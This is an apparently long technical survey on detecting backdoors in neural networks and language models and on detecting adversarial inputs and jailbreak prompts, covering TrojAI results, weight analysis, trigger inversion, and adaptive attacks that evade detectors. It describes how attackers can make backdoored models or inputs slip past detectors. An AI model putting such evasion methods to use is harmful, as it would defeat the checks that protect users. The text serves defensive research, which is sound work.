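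The singular values measure how strongly a matrix amplifies inputs along a set of independent directions. One statistic based on them is the stable rank, which is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. A matrix with four singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 4. If a backdoor makes one direction three times as strong, the stable rank falls to

(9 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 9 = 1.33,

although each individual weight may have changed only a little.

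Reese and colleagues give these results for rounds 12 to 18:

| Round | ROC AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Language (question answering) | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

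In the third malware round, the detector still ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a 50% probability of being backdoored. It must have assigned high probabilities to many wrong answers.

The method was fast in six of the seven rounds, taking between 9 and 50 minutes per round for all models together. The object detection round took 34 hours because the team extracted far more statistics and computed singular values for many large matrices.

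### Linear weight analysis

A simpler approach skips the statistics and uses the weights directly. It puts all weights of a model into one long vector w and fits a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a backdoor as

1 / ( 1 + e^−(c · w + d) ).

The coefficients c and the constant d come from the reference models. This works only if a flat boundary can separate the clean weight vectors from the backdoored ones.

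A network can have millions of weights, but each TrojAI round in this experiment provided only 120 to 288 training models. With so many weights, some will separate the clean training models from the backdoored ones by chance. To reduce the number of weights, the method first fits a separate logistic regression to each tensor (a block of weights, such as the matrix of one layer) and keeps the 25 most informative. It then tests each weight in these tensors individually and keeps the 1,000 whose ROC AUC is furthest from 0.5.

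Two further steps make the models easier to compare. Normalisation gives tensors a common scale, so that a tensor with large weights doesn't dominate. Reference subtraction subtracts the weights of a reference model from those of every other model, which helps because most TrojAI models were fine-tuned from public pretrained networks and shared most of what they had learned. Without the subtraction, the ROC AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 for object detection in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 for question answering. The subtraction made no difference in the two reinforcement-learning rounds.

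### Why the order of neurons matters

Comparing weights by position assumes that the same position has the same role in every model. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden neurons:

y = 3 · ReLU(2x) + 5 · ReLU(−x).

Swapping the neurons gives

y = 5 · ReLU(−x) + 3 · ReLU(2x),

which is the same function. But the weight vector, with the incoming weights first, changes from (2, −1, 3, 5) to (−1, 2, 5, 3), so the two networks differ in every position. If a backdoor strengthens the neuron that responds to positive inputs, the change appears in positions 1 and 3 of one network and in positions 2 and 4 of the other. A layer with ten neurons has 3.6 million possible orders, and networks trained from different random starting weights have no reason to settle on the same one.

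Linear weight analysis can deal with this by sorting the weights within each tensor. Both networks above then have the incoming weights (−1, 2) and the outgoing weights (3, 5). However, sorting also discards the information about which weights belong together. The network

y = 5 · ReLU(2x) + 3 · ReLU(−x)

has the same sorted weights, but for x = 1 it returns 10 instead of 6.

Whether sorting helps therefore depends on how the models were initialised. The table compares ROC AUC with and without sorting. The first four rows come from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose models started from random weights. The last three come from TrojAI's round 11, where models typically started from pretrained networks.

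| Models | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Models that start from the same pretrained network mostly keep its neuron order, so sorting their neurons only loses information. A defender should therefore find out where a suspect model came from before choosing a method. The unsorted result for CIFAR-100 is an exception. Perhaps those backdoors left detectable changes in the output layer, where the list of classes determines the neuron order.

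The challenge results are averages over several trials, each with only about 25 held-out models. Another experiment used 400 models trained from scratch on Fashion-MNIST. With sorting, 20 training models were enough for a ROC AUC above 0.95, and the method reached up to 0.99 on models whose trigger differed from the one in the training models.

The ICSI statistics avoid the problem, since a mean, a norm or a set of singular values stays the same when neurons swap places. Researchers at SRI International instead built networks that learn their own order-independent features. Ignoring the order greatly reduces what such a network has to learn. A general function of N inputs, with terms up to the second order, has N² + N + 1 coefficients. If the order of the inputs must not matter, it can only have the form

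a + b · Σx + c · Σx² + d · (Σx)²,

which has four coefficients for any N.

On the first malware round, a network of this kind reached a ROC AUC of 0.80 from raw weights, compared with 0.67 from histograms of weights and singular values. Both were far below the 0.99 from ICSI's statistics. The raw-weight version also needed too much memory for larger models, as ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights didn't fit into 24 gigabytes.

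### Larger models and more varied ones

ICSI found that, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger, detection accuracy fell as models grew. A larger model can spread a backdoor over more weights. If a trigger has to add 10 to the target's score through 100 weights, each multiplying an activation of 1, each weight must increase by 0.1. With 10,000 weights, an increase of 0.001 is enough. If weights in both networks normally vary by about 0.05, the first change is twice the normal variation and the second is a fiftieth of it. Reese and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when a large network has an easy task, because many of its weights then contribute little to normal performance and can carry a backdoor without affecting accuracy.

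They also warn against reading too much into the trend. A larger model provides more statistics, so the classifier needs more reference models to avoid overfitting. Accuracy may therefore fall because the collection is too small, even if the backdoor is still visible in the weights. Network designs also differ in ways unrelated to size. For example, backdoors may be easier to detect in ResNet-like networks than in VGG-like ones.

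Results from the rounds suggest that the variety of models in a collection matters at least as much as their number. Rounds 10 and 13 both covered object detection. The models in round 10 had two designs and shared one dataset, and linear weight analysis reached a ROC AUC of 0.96. Round 13 used three designs and several datasets, and the same method fell to 0.52, which is close to chance. Round 13 also had slightly fewer reference models (121 instead of 144), so each combination of design and dataset had only a few examples.

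Model size does not easily explain the result on the third malware round, since ICSI's method processed that round faster than any other. Both weight methods also reached at least 0.95 on the question-answering models, even though these included RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input change that activates the backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as models grew. A team led by Purdue University used it to achieve ROC AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96 in 11 rounds on images, text and object detection. In round 13, the team's method ODSCAN reached 0.93, compared with 0.75 for weight statistics and 0.52 for linear weight analysis. Trigger inversion starts a new search for each model, so it depends less on having similar reference models.

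The advantage did not hold in every round. In round 11, on image classification, linear weight analysis scored 0.99, while the best inversion result was 0.86. In the last two malware rounds, the best results listed under inversion (0.99 and 0.71) were nearly the same as those for weight statistics (0.99 and 0.72).

Some of the results in the inversion chapter also come from methods that do not search for a trigger. The two perfect scores in reinforcement learning came from an SRI detector that measures how strongly an agent's decisions respond to small changes in what it observes, then passes these measurements to a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored agents. TopoTrigger, another SRI method, reconstructs triggers but uses a trained classifier to decide whether they are real. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. The comparison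 is therefore partly between two ways of representing a model as input to a classifier.

Scanners and weight classifiers still differ clearly in how much computation they need. In round 10, backdoor detectors had ten minutes per model. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse would have taken 50 hours on average, because an object detector returns many boxes per image and any of them could be the attacker's target. ODSCAN reduced this to a few hundred seconds by focusing on the boxes and pairs of classes that looked most promising after a few steps. Once trained, a weight classifier needs far less time per model, but building the reference collection can take a lot of computation.

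Inversion also provides a trigger that an analyst can test. A weight classifier returns only a probability, and an attacker can evade it by training a backdoored model to have weights like those of a clean one. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models by their weights, then using inversion to check the suspicious ones.

### Detectors that fit one round too closely

A detector trained on a collection can learn the peculiarities of that collection instead of general signs of a backdoor. The evaluation teams tested this in two ways, both with image classifiers. They first ran the detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds. The rounds had the same task, so a detector that had learned general signs should have worked on all of them.

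Most detectors did not do well on all three rounds. The Purdue team's round 2 detectors did well on round 2, poorly on round 3 and slightly worse on round 4. Several of its round 3 detectors also worked on round 2, but none worked on round 4. By round 4, the team had detectors that did well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably well on round 3. Another team's detectors did well on round 3 but failed on rounds 2 and 4. The Purdue team's progress suggests that exposure to more kinds of model helped, although the team built its later detectors when the earlier rounds' models were already available, which gave them an advantage.

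The other test compared performance on the training, test and holdout models of round 4. The Purdue team's second, third and fourth submissions scored very well on the training models and poorly on the rest. Its fifth submission did worse on the training models but better on the test and holdout models, and was the first to beat the target of 0.345. In the submissions the evaluators examined, test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so teams had apparently not learned about the test set through repeated attempts.

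Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors were robust to changes in network design or dataset but very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. A defender who downloads a model often cannot find out these settings.

Combining detectors from different teams can reduce dependence on one team's choices. In round 3, evaluators fed the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams into a random forest, which achieved a cross-entropy of 0.148 on holdout models. Five selected detectors did almost as well (0.149). Random forests that used only one team's detectors had average scores 0.08, 0.15 and 0.23 worse. The evaluators trained these forests on labelled models from the same round, so the improvement doesn't show that a combination would work better on a new kind of model.

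### Natural trojans

Some false alarms may come from natural trojans, which Reese and colleagues also call "natural vulnerabilities". To find candidates, evaluators took each team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors classified as backdoored. In the test sets of the first 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models met this criterion. The share ranged from 1% to 14% per round.

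The evaluators then checked whether these models had anything in common. For each training setting, they compared the candidates with 10,000 random, equally large groups of clean models and marked the setting if the candidates were more unusual than 95% of the groups. In round 4, they marked only the strength of adversarial training, which tended to be higher for the candidates. Adversarial training exposes a model to deliberately perturbed inputs to make it more robust. In round 5, half of the candidates were trained on the same grocery-review dataset, one of 11 in the round.

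About one in twenty irrelevant settings would pass this test by chance, so a single pass is weak evidence. Strong adversarial training recurred among the candidates in several rounds, but this is hard to reconcile with the Purdue team's experience. That team found that natural triggers were common in models without adversarial training, such as those in round 2, yet only two of that round's 72 clean models were candidates. The models that confuse several detectors may therefore not be the ones with the most natural triggers.

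The evaluators searched more directly for natural triggers in the round 11 traffic-sign classifiers by optimising patches to make each model misclassify as many images as possible in the same way. They tried three patch sizes, on the sign and in the background, with five random starts each. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5–15% of it and were similar to the attackers' real triggers.

In some backdoored models, this search recovered the real backdoor. Among small patches on signs that worked more than 80% of the time, 73% led to the attacker's target class if the original class had a trigger, compared with 18% if it had none. After the evaluators removed patches that shared an original or target class with a real trigger, patch success rates had similar distributions in clean and backdoored models. None of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, whereas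 the real triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural vulnerabilities had probably not distorted the programme's results.

A limit on the success rate could then separate natural triggers from planted ones if the search recovered the planted trigger accurately, but in object detection it often doesn't. When an attacker trains the model to respond only to the exact trigger, ODSCAN's reconstructions often succeed on only 50–70% of images. Adversarial patches for clean models can also succeed on more than 50%, so ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in its predictions.

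Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue team, first finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between images of classes A and B also swaps the predictions. These neurons represent the natural difference between the classes. It then does the same for images of class A with and without the suspected trigger. If the two sets overlap substantially, the trigger probably imitates features of class B and is natural. Adding this check raised the overall accuracy of ABS by 17–41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. An attacker could presumably defeat this check by planting a trigger made of natural features of the target class.

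### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Most TrojAI rounds used backdoors that almost always worked, but an attacker may not need one that reliable. If a trigger works 20% of the time and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Such a backdoor may need fewer poisoned examples and leave a weaker trace.

Evaluators tested this with models that NIST had trained but excluded from the official rounds because their backdoors were too unreliable. In question answering, the official models had to score above 0.75 on triggered inputs. The excluded models performed well on clean inputs, but most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered ones, and none exceeded 0.6. The evaluators ran every detector that teams had submitted to this round by March 2024. The median loss in ROC AUC was below 0.05, so the detectors found the unreliable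 backdoors almost as well as the reliable ones.

The result was different for large language models. Four teams each had a detector with a perfect ROC AUC of 1.00 on the official models, whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models whose triggers all worked less often than that, the detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. Twelve models are too few to measure the drop precisely, but they show that a perfect score on the official models didn't guarantee detection of a weaker backdoor.

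### Other domains and large language models

Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer poorly between domains. A technique that works on images often fails on text, and even when teams kept the same general approach, adapting it took substantial work. For example, a weight classifier's statistics can be computed for any network, but the patterns it has learned from malware detectors may mean nothing in an image classifier, so it needs a new reference collection.

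Detectors sometimes transferred within a domain. SRI's reinforcement-learning detector had a ROC AUC of 0.99 for agents in one simulated environment and, without adjustment, 0.98 for agents in a randomised version of it. The detector measures how an agent's decisions depend on its observations, and this dependence has a similar meaning in both environments.

For large language models, Reese and colleagues are more pessimistic. They describe a security crisis in which traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible, because the number of possible text inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The April 2024 round did produce perfect scores, but its triggers and the attacker's responses were fixed sequences of words, which are much easier to search for. BAIT, the Purdue team's detector, exploited this by searching for the fixed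 response instead of the trigger. It scored 1.00 in both versions of the round, and in the second it did so on the first attempt, without adjustment.

An experiment on models trained for the same round suggests that activations contain a strong signal once a backdoor fires. Evaluators computed the average difference in activations at each layer between inputs with and without the known trigger, then used it to recognise when the backdoor was active. The best layer for each backdoor had an average ROC AUC of 0.935, and performance usually levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers. The AUC was highest (0.998) when the attacker had trained the model to give its response immediately after the trigger, and fell to 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compute this difference in activations. When the evaluators searched one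 smaller language model for backdoor features without using labels, they found none that responded specifically to the trigger.

The pessimistic verdict is therefore based less on failures in the rounds than on attacks and systems that TrojAI hardly tested. The programme did not systematically cover models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models or AI agents. Building a reference collection for them would also be far more expensive, since every example is a large model that someone has to train.

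## Adversarial inputs: testing whether one input's activations look normal

A defender looks for adversarial examples by testing each input as it arrives. In this setting the network is clean and the training data usually are too, so the network's activations on the training data show what is normal. The detectors below compare a new input's activations with those. Some other detectors examine the explanation of the prediction instead.

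Neural Cleanse tests a model by measuring the smallest change that moves all images into a class. An activation-based detector instead tests a single input by measuring how far its activations lie from those of a class's examples. An image can lie far from every class even in a network whose classes are all equally hard to reach.

### The attacks used in the experiments

Most of the attacks in these experiments follow the network's gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step,

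x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇J(x) ),

where J is the network's loss for the correct label and ε is the size of the change to each pixel. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps. DeepFool looks for the nearest class boundary.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, use a stronger attack from their earlier work. It searches for a small change directly, by minimising

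‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( Z(other) − Z(t), −κ ).

Z(t) is the network's score for the target class t, and Z(other) is the highest score among the other classes. The constant c balances the size of the change against its effect. With κ = 0 the image only just crosses into the target class, and a larger κ makes the network more confident in the wrong answer.

### Kernel density in the last hidden layer

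Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume that real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. An attacker who makes a network label a cat as a dog hasn't produced a picture of a dog, so the activations may lie in a region with few training images of dogs. Their detector measures this with

K(x) = (1/n) Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² ),

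where φ(x) is the activation vector of the last hidden layer and the sum runs over the n training images s of the class that the network predicts for x. A low K makes the input suspicious.

The bandwidth σ determines how near a training image must be to contribute much to the estimate. With σ = 1, an image at a distance of 1 contributes 0.37 and one at a distance of 3 contributes 0.0001. If σ is too small, even normal inputs can be too far from the training images to get a high estimate. If it is too large, the estimate becomes so smooth that unusual inputs no longer stand out.

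Density can't reveal an adversarial example that lands close to the class it imitates, so Feinman and colleagues added a second measurement. They run each input 50 times while switching off randomly chosen neurons, a technique called dropout, and record how much the predictions vary. Density, in turn, detects examples that this measurement misses. When BIM pushed CIFAR-10 images far past the class boundary, only 4.0% had more variable predictions than the originals, but 98.8% had a lower density.

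A logistic regression on both measurements reached a ROC AUC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN across all attacks. On CIFAR-10, the AUC ranged from 0.72 for FGSM to 0.95 for the long version of BIM. The comparison set contained both clean images and images with random noise, so a detector that flagged every noisy image would have scored badly.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

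Two points can have equally dense surroundings but differently arranged neighbours. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) measures this arrangement. Doubling a disc's radius multiplies its area by four, and doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by eight. Dividing the logarithm of this growth factor by ln 2 gives the dimension, which is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2 for the disc and ln 8 / ln 2 = 3 for the ball.

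Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies the same idea to the data around a point x. If F(r) is the probability that a random example lies within a distance r of x, then

LID = limit of r · F′(r) / F(r) as r approaches 0.

When F(r) grows in proportion to r^m, this equals m. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r(1) to r(k) to the k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) ≈ −1 / [ (1/k) Σ ln( r(i) / r(k) ) ].

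With k = 3, neighbours at distances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 give an estimated dimension of 1.4, while neighbours at 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 9.1. Neighbours at almost equal distances indicate a high dimension because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its edge.

Images of one class vary in a limited number of ways, but an attacker can usually change every pixel independently. The altered image therefore tends to leave the surface on which normal images lie, and its neighbours come from several classes. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a normal point and an adversarial point have the same kernel density, 0.92, but the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one, so LID distinguishes them when density does not.

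The detector estimates an input's LID at every layer, using the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 normal images. A logistic regression then combines the estimates. Training it requires adversarial examples as well as clean and noisy images, so the defender must choose at least one attack in advance.

Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, LID reached a ROC AUC of 0.992 on MNIST, 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and 0.976 on SVHN. Density and dropout together reached 0.954, 0.938 and 0.907. LID was weakest against FGSM on CIFAR-10, at 0.82. A detector trained only on FGSM still reached 0.93 against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

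Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector. They added an LID term to the attack's objective, so that the attack would lower the image's LID while changing its class. On 1,000 images per dataset, this attack failed at least 95.7% of the time against a detector that used one layer, and always against one that used all layers. But the attack computed LID at only one layer, so it did not directly target LID at the other layers that the second detector used.

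A failed search also doesn't prove that no evasive image exists. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that LID was ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacker created the images on a different network. This attack requires less knowledge of the target than the one Ma and colleagues tried.

### Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise each class by the average μ(c) of its activation vectors. They also estimate one covariance matrix Σ for the variation around these averages in all classes. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to class c is

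d²(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ(c)).

As in SCAn, the factor Σ⁻¹ measures deviations relative to the normal variation in each direction.

Suppose class A has the mean (0, 0), and its two features are uncorrelated with variances of 4 and 1. For an input with the feature vector (2, 3),

d² = 2²/4 + 3²/1 = 4/4 + 9/1 = 10.

The vector (3, 2) is just as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but its d² is only 6.25 because more of its deviation lies along the feature that varies more.

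If there is also a class B with the mean (6, 3), the input (2, 3) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4²/4 + 0 = 4 from B. The detector uses this distance because B is the nearest class in Mahalanobis distance, although A is nearer in ordinary squared distance (13 compared with 16). If the features follow a normal distribution, about 14% of genuine members of B are at least this far from its mean, so the input isn't unusual. If A were the only class, the input's squared distance would be 10, which would put it among the most distant 0.7% of A's members.

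These percentages apply to two features. With 512 features, the average squared distance of a class's own members would be 512, so a useful threshold depends on the number of features. The method also assumes that each class's activations are roughly normally distributed and vary in the same way across classes. Lee and colleagues support this assumption by showing that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the network's own prediction.

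They then extended the detector to measure the distance at several layers and combine the results with a logistic regression. They also changed each input slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class, which in their experiments affected normal inputs more than abnormal ones. When they gave a network trained on CIFAR-10 images of house numbers from SVHN, these two additions raised the share of house numbers that the detector flagged from 54.5% to 96.4%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

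The table gives results on adversarial examples for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The first ROC AUC in each cell is for a detector trained on the attack it is tested on, and the second is for one trained only on FGSM.

| Detector | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and prediction confidence | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
| LID | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.82 / 0.78 |
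| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.78 | 0.96 / 0.94 |

The value of 0.16 is far below chance, so the detector trained on FGSM rated most BIM images as more normal than clean ones. Mahalanobis distance did best here and in most of the other settings. LID reached only 0.82 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 0.989 in the experiments by Ma and colleagues, who used a different network and different attack settings. None of the attacks in the table was designed to evade the detector.

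### Ten detectors against attackers who know them

Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated ten detection methods from seven papers, including both measurements from Feinman and colleagues. They considered three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows the detector and all its parameters. The third knows the detection method and how the defender trained the detector, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

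The table summarises the results for the first two. Several methods use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by a list of directions, starting with the one along which the data vary most. "Larger change" is the average size of the change the attacker had to make, compared with an unprotected network.

| Method | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
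|---|---|---|
| Extra output class for adversarial examples | MNIST: 98.5% detected; CIFAR-10: 70% at a 40% false positive rate | Always succeeds with a 10% larger change on MNIST |
| Second network that examines the image | MNIST: 98% accuracy; CIFAR-10: as above | Always succeeds with a change about 10% larger on MNIST |
| Second network that examines inner layers | CIFAR-10: 81% at a 28% false positive rate | Succeeds with a 34% larger change |
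| PCA of the pixels | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds |
| Classifier limited to the first PCA directions | Not tested | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of inner layers, first stage | MNIST: 62% at a 37% false positive rate; CIFAR-10: 56% at 40% | Not needed |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | Fails with 100 images on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
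| Kernel density | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST with an 86% larger change |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST: 75%; CIFAR-10: 95% | 98% success; 80% larger change on MNIST, about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image first | Stops 80% of attacks that only just cross the boundary | Succeeds without a larger change |

Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10 even against the attacker unaware of the detector, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92.4% of images from a Carlini–Wagner attack. They used a version of the attack that changes few pixels, whereas Carlini and Wagner used one that keeps the overall change small. The networks also differed. Only some adversarial examples therefore had a lower density than the originals.

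On MNIST, where the density test did work, the attack had two steps:

1. Find an adversarial image without considering the detector.
2. Start from that image and continue the search with an added penalty, max( −ln K(x′) − τ, 0 ).

Here τ is the median of −ln K over the training images. The penalty disappears once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of them. The resulting images evaded the detector, although the changes were large enough for people to start noticing them. The attack worked equally well when the attacker estimated density from a separate 5% of the training set, without the defender's data.

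Carlini and Wagner needed two attempts to evade the dropout uncertainty detector. They first treated the detector's output as an extra class and set the search to avoid it, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. The uncertainty depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c suited the whole search. They then fixed several random choices of which neurons to switch off and searched for one image that fooled all the resulting networks. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The first attempt alone would have made the detector seem much more secure than it was, which is a reason for caution about the failed attack on LID.

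PCA worked on MNIST because the pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks make them slightly positive. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and an attacker on MNIST can leave those pixels unchanged.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from normal images. They considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that their attacks had not completely broken, even though the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked normal to people. They recommend that anyone who proposes a detector should:

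- test it against strong iterative attacks, not only FGSM;
- show that an attacker with full knowledge of the detector fails;
- report true and false positive rates, including the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%;
- use more datasets than MNIST;
- release the code, which the developers of seven of the ten methods had not done.

Later re-evaluations had similar outcomes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examines defences that only prevent gradient searches from finding adversarial examples, and reports successful attacks on seven of nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR conference. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that few defences designed to withstand adaptive attackers had succeeded. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on another thirteen defences,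 and Tramèr cites it in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) for attacks that completely broke detectors. These re-evaluations cover other defences as well as detectors.

### Robust detection implies robust classification

Tramèr proves that if computing time doesn't matter, rejecting a suspicious image is nearly as hard as finding its correct class, even though rejection seems easier.

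Call a detector robust at radius ε for an image x if it accepts x and classifies it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly classifies every input within a distance ε of x. Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything. For an input x′, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it returns a class, return the same class.
2. If it rejects x′, search within a distance ε/2 of x′ for an input that it accepts.
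3. Return the class that the detector gives to this input. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x′. The search in step 2 must find an input that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x′. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and so within ε of x. The detector gives only correct classes within ε of x, so the classifier's answer is correct whether it comes from step 1 or step 3.

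A detector that is robust at a radius of 8/255 per pixel thus yields a classifier that is robust at 4/255. The argument resembles one about error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε, by rejecting any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2. This detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

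The classifier is impractical because step 2 requires an exhaustive search through a neural network's inputs. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that researchers don't know how to convert extra computation into robustness. Networks trained on adversarial examples classify all CIFAR-10 training images robustly, so their errors on new images seem to come from a lack of training data. So a very strong claim about detection implies a breakthrough in classification.

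Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. For those that report error rates, the implied robust accuracy is at least

1 − ( false positive rate + false negative rate + error rate on clean images ).

One detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best known classifier at half the radius reached 10%. In total, 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers more robust than any then known. They included all three detectors described above:

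| Detector | Dataset and radius ε | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10, 2.7 (Euclidean) | at least 43% | 36% |
| LID | MNIST, 4.2 (Euclidean) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. A detector's error rate against FGSM or BIM can be lower than its error rate against the worst change within the same radius, so the implied accuracies are probably far too high.

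Methods with mathematical guarantees don't have this problem, and their results closely match the theory. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection, but if a detector achieved what its developers claim, they would also have made a major advance in classification. It also doesn't rule out a fast detector for a task on which every robust classifier is slow, because the classifier it constructs is slow too. Researchers have shown that learning a robust classifier is computationally hard for some artificial tasks, but these results don't carry over to detection.

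The detector also keeps an advantage in this comparison, since it covers changes twice as large as the classifier does. The theorem concerns the worst possible change, so a detector that fails against an adaptive attacker may still catch someone who runs a standard attack without knowing the detector is there.

Finally, the proof requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels that the attacker changes, doesn't obey it, so the proof doesn't cover the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on stop signs. Backdoored models need separate proofs because the attacker changes the model as well as the input.

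### Mahalanobis distance for language-model prompts

The original experiments with the three detectors used small images from at most 100 classes. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies Mahalanobis distance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to give answers it would normally refuse. The detector estimates the mean and covariance of features from legitimate prompts and flags a new prompt if its distance from the mean exceeds a threshold. The legitimate prompts include openly harmful requests, so the detector flags signs of manipulation rather than harmful topics.

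The features come from several layers and are strongly correlated, which makes the covariance matrix hard to invert. If a small sample happens to have a variance of only 0.0001 in some direction, Σ⁻¹ multiplies squared deviations in that direction by 10,000, and a harmless prompt can look extreme. The detector therefore uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one that has equal variance in every direction. For example, mixing in 10% of a matrix with a variance of 1 would raise the variance of 0.0001 to about 0.1 and lower the multiplier to about 10.

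The Mahalanobis distances of legitimate prompts were well separated from those of JB-GCG, a set of adversarial prompts introduced in the same paper, and the detector also worked well on other types of jailbreak. The separation on JB-GCG was the reason for building the detector, so it doesn't show how the detector would perform against prompts optimised to have a small distance. An attacker could add the distance to the search objective, as Carlini and Wagner did with kernel density.

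## Language models: detecting a backdoor without a fixed list of classes

A classifier has a fixed list of possible outputs, so a defender can test each class as the attacker's target. A language model writes text one token at a time, choosing from a fixed vocabulary of words and parts of words. The attacker's target can be any text, or a type of behaviour such as writing insecure code. Detectors for language models still look for unusual distances, activations and weights, but without a list of targets to test.

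### What changes when the output is text

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, uses the language model LLaMA2-7B to show why a defender can't test every target. The model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000^7, or about 3.4 × 10^31, possible outputs of seven tokens.

Searching for the trigger is also harder, because gradient descent relies on small adjustments and a word can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. The trigger has to make the model produce every token of the target in the right order, and it has to do so on many different prompts. Shen and colleagues adapted five existing methods to search for the trigger and the target together. On one backdoored model, four of these searches ended with a loss of about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. Over 122 models, the five methods had an average ROC AUC of about 0.61.

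Ordinary words can look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model towards the answer "positive". A search for triggers has to exclude such words, which resemble the natural trojans in image classifiers.

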